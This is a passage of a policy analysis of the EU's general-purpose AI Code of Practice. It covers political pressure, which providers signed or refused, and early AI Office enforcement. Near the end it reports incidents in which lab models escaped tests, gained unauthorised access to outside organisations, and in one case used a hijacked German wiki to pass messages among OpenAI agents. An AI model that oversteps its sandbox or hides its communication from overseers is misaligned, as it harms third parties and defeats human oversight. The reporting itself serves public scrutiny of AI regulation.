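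Later that month, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. The threat concerned digital policy broadly, not the Code in particular.

The US Mission to the EU, which represents the American government in Brussels, then sent a letter calling the Code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter, which Bloomberg reported in late April. In August 2025, after the Code came out, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

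Farrell's op-ed appeared on 8 April, after Vance's speech and the first tariff threat but before the Mission's letter became public. He was responding to a hostile political climate rather than to a known American demand about the Code.

The American letter became public more than six weeks after the third draft, so it probably did not cause that draft's changes to discrimination and copyright. Vance's speech came a month before the draft and could have influenced it. Benifei thought American pressure was playing a part, and warned that it would be "very naive" to expect that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration.

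But the Commission also had its own reasons to be lenient with companies, and it was already moving in the direction American officials wanted. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) links the Commission's turn towards simpler rules to Draghi's report and to a plan to make Europe a leading "AI continent".

The Mission did not get its pause. The Code came out late, but the AI Office attributed the delay to requests for more feedback from all sides. STM, an association of academic publishers, reported in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that rightsholders were also unhappy with the March draft, and that Spain was among the governments that wanted a comprehensive revision.

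### Why did European companies ask for a delay?

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, published an open letter to the Commission. They asked for a two-year pause on both the rules for high-risk systems, then due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due within a month. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making it harder for European companies to compete.

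The letter shows that opposition to the rules was not purely American. Apart from Mistral, most of these companies mainly use AI or build on models made by others. Farrell had argued that strict rules for providers would help such companies, so their opposition counts slightly against his argument. But he was mostly concerned about small companies, and these companies were large. Many of them also had more to fear from the high-risk rules than from the Code.

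The Commission refused the next day. Regnier told reporters there would be no pause and no grace period. The Digital Omnibus later gave the chief executives much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, but none for general-purpose models.

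## Which companies signed the Code, and what does that mean for its credibility?

Most of the large Western providers signed the Code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only one chapter. The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code, but by September it listed only 21. Eight little-known companies, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, were no longer on the list, but no well-known provider had left. One company, AI Studio Delta, was new. Some of the eight may never have needed to sign, because a company that only builds on other companies' models generally has none of a provider's duties.

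| Provider (September 2026) | Safety and security chapter | Transparency and copyright chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta, Apple, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |

The other full signatories include IBM, Canada's Cohere, and Germany's Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. No Chinese company was on the September list. Apple and Hugging Face were also missing, although the AI Office had listed both for the providers' workshops.

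Farrell does not appear to have published an assessment of the sign-ups. An anonymous source in Corporate Europe Observatory's report, not Farrell, said the Code would be "a joke" without signatures.

### Why did companies sign or refuse?

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, a day after the Code came out, that it intended to sign. It presented this as part of a commitment to give Europeans capable and secure models. It also complained that Europe had focused too much on regulation, and promoted its programme of AI partnerships with governments, so the announcement was partly a sales pitch.

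Google waited until 30 July to sign the Code. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, hoped the Code would help Europeans get good AI tools, but he worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Google still signed all three chapters, so these reservations do not reduce its commitments.

xAI announced the next day that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach.

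Meta had already refused on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He cited the European chief executives who had asked for a delay two weeks earlier, and predicted that the rules would hold back advanced models in Europe and the companies building on them.

Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. His complaint about scope resembles the one Martin Ebers made about the third draft, and it has some basis because the final Code still requires external assessment in many cases. But the chairs had removed the check on third-party datasets, another measure Ebers objected to. Meta may also have had a reason Kaplan did not give. At the time it let anyone download its main models, which gives a provider much less control over how people use them.

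Meta was still refusing to sign the Code in September 2026. It did sign the separate, much narrower code on labelling AI-generated content, where the European Commission lists it alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is therefore willing to sign a voluntary EU code when it can accept the terms, so its refusal looks more like an objection to the text of the general-purpose AI Code.

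### What does signing change?

Providers sign the Code to signal that they intend to follow it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that providers that have not signed carry out a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with those in the Code. Meta, which rejected the Code, may therefore still have to make this comparison.

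The Commission promised signatories some leniency in the first year. If a company did not fulfill every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply rather than accuse it of breaking the Code or the Act.

This mattered less than it sounds, because the Commission could not yet fine any company, whether or not it had signed. The main benefit was some assurance that an early lapse would not count against a company later. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, also remembers supervision in that period as "very cooperative" in general (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), so companies that had not signed may have received similar treatment.

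Signatories gained a regular channel to their regulator. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a group, led by the AI Office, that first met at the end of January 2026 and coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. The group is useful for working out what vague commitments mean in practice. It also continues the privileged access that campaigners criticised during the drafting, though any provider can now get that access by signing.

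CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, claimed when the Code came out that signatories would be at a disadvantage to non-signatories. Incident reporting might be one example. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets specific deadlines, such as five days for an initial report once a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory that reports on the ninth day has clearly missed the deadline, while a non-signatory that takes as long can argue that the delay was reasonable.

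CCIA is therefore right that signing makes some failures easier to prove. But the non-signatory has more to explain to the AI Office, and it cannot know whether the Office will accept nine days. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed even though their large legal departments could have handled this. They presumably thought the certainty was worth the extra exposure, or that refusing would look bad.

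### How does Farrell compare the EU with Britain?

In April 2026, Farrell wrote about what happens when a government has only companies' promises to rely on, in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). The article is about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of vulnerabilities in software the internet depends on. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to selected American companies that run critical infrastructure so they could fix the flaws.

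Farrell admires how Britain responded. Within six days of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later, the government wrote to business leaders about the danger. Farrell attributes this response partly to the institute's closeness to senior politicians and its ability to pay technical experts double the normal civil service salary.

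Farrell sees a weakness in Britain's approach, which "relies entirely on the voluntary goodwill" of the companies. The institute could not force a developer to submit its next model for testing. The AI Act, by contrast, gives providers legal duties, which Farrell argues begin as early as pre-training if the company plans to sell the model in the EU.

He mentions the Code only once, in passing, but the contrast helps to explain how a voluntary Code can survive a refusal. If a large company rejects a purely voluntary pledge, the government has nothing to enforce. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it is still bound by Articles 53 and 55, and the AI Office kept its powers over Meta. A missing signature therefore weakens the EU's position less than it would weaken Britain's, though the Office still has to settle separately with Meta what counts as a good evaluation or a prompt report.

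In April 2026, though, the difference had little practical effect. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, which was also an act of goodwill. Virkkunen pointed out that complying with information requests and, where necessary, providing access to models would become mandatory only in August. Farrell was right about the law, but he did not mention that these requirements had not yet taken effect.

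He also thinks the Act is too weak. In 2025 he defended the Code, which lets companies release models without permission, but a year later he wanted a future revision of the Act to require authorisation before a company can put a model with systemic risk on the market. He compares this with the EU's rules for medicines and aircraft. Signatures would then matter much less, since a company would need approval whether or not it had signed. Authorisation would also bring the delays that come with drug approval.

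### Does the Code cover enough of the leading providers?

The fall from 28 names to 21 matters very little, because few of those companies make the most capable models. Among the American companies competing at that level, only Meta has not signed the safety chapter. Mistral, Europe's best-known provider, signed the whole Code, although it had joined the call for a delay. The Code has therefore done well at attracting the developers of the most capable models.

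The absence of Chinese companies is a larger gap than Meta's. Chinese companies made about a quarter of the large models in Silicon Continent's count, and European firms can download many Chinese models free and run them on their own computers. If the company in Ghent built its maths tutor on one of these models, it might get little documentation, partly because of the Act's exemption for open-source models. It would help if the model's developer signed the Code, but the exemption would still exist.

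High take-up can also mean that the rules are too easy. We can't tell from the signatures whether companies won concessions by threatening not to sign, as Nemitz and Oueslati had feared. But Meta and xAI were each unwilling to accept something in the final text, which suggests that it still asked for more than they would have chosen to do.

xAI's partial signature removed the agreed method of compliance for two of the three chapters, but not the underlying duties. xAI did not have to adopt the Code's standard documentation form or its specific copyright measures.

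Rightsholders and small companies are the most likely to notice. Suppose the firm in Ghent wants to compare xAI's model with Mistral's. Mistral has committed to the standard form, but xAI can organise the same information in its own way, so the firm has more work to do and may miss something. xAI did sign the chapter on large-scale risks, which Farrell most wanted to protect.

The greater danger was that other companies would copy xAI and sign only the chapters they liked, but none had by September 2026. If Google had declined to sign the copyright chapter, for example, rightsholders would have lost far more than they did from xAI's decision, and the Commission would have found it harder to call the Code a common standard.

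### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler writes that the Office now expects providers to have prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

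Virkkunen described the requests two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

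She said that some developers had received no request about safety because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This fits the promise to go easier on companies that cooperate, although she did not say that signing was the criterion. The Commission did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the Office is at least trying to reach beyond the mostly Western signatories.

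AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a request of this kind as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not responding.

Signing the safety chapter had also not been enough to stop three providers' models from breaking into outside systems, which gave the AI Office a much harder problem that summer. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked a popular platform for programmers during security tests, and Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

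Signing the Code also did not always lead to prompt reports. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. In another case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI did report that incident, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found that the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time.

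It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and that a model that escapes during testing may not be on the market yet. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. Farrell had taken a similar view in April, at least for models intended for the EU.

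This uncertainty makes the Code more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the promises they made by signing, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office has no such promises from Meta. But breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act to impose a fine.

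The Office has tried to use its powers by sending requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). This is the best evidence so far that the Code is more than a public relations exercise, because the Office did not simply accept what two of the Code's most prominent signatories disclosed.

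Critics still think the Office is too slow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, argues that the Office cannot enforce the Act through information requests alone. Benifei believes the Office's powers are sufficient, but wants the Commission to give the Office more political support, money and technical expertise.

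Staffing constrains the Office, where only about 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety. Farrell complained in April that its technology specialists' contracts had to be renewed yearly and could last at most six years, which makes it hard to compete with AI companies for talent. He also complained that the post of lead scientific adviser was still empty. The Commission has since appointed Professor Abate. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes his research as concerning the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

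The Commission is also preparing for long cases. Under draft rules from October 2026, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That would give a small staff time to build a case against a company with far more lawyers. But a fine imposed years later would do nothing about a dangerous model in the meantime, so the AI Office's power to demand changes to a model or restrict it matters more for safety.
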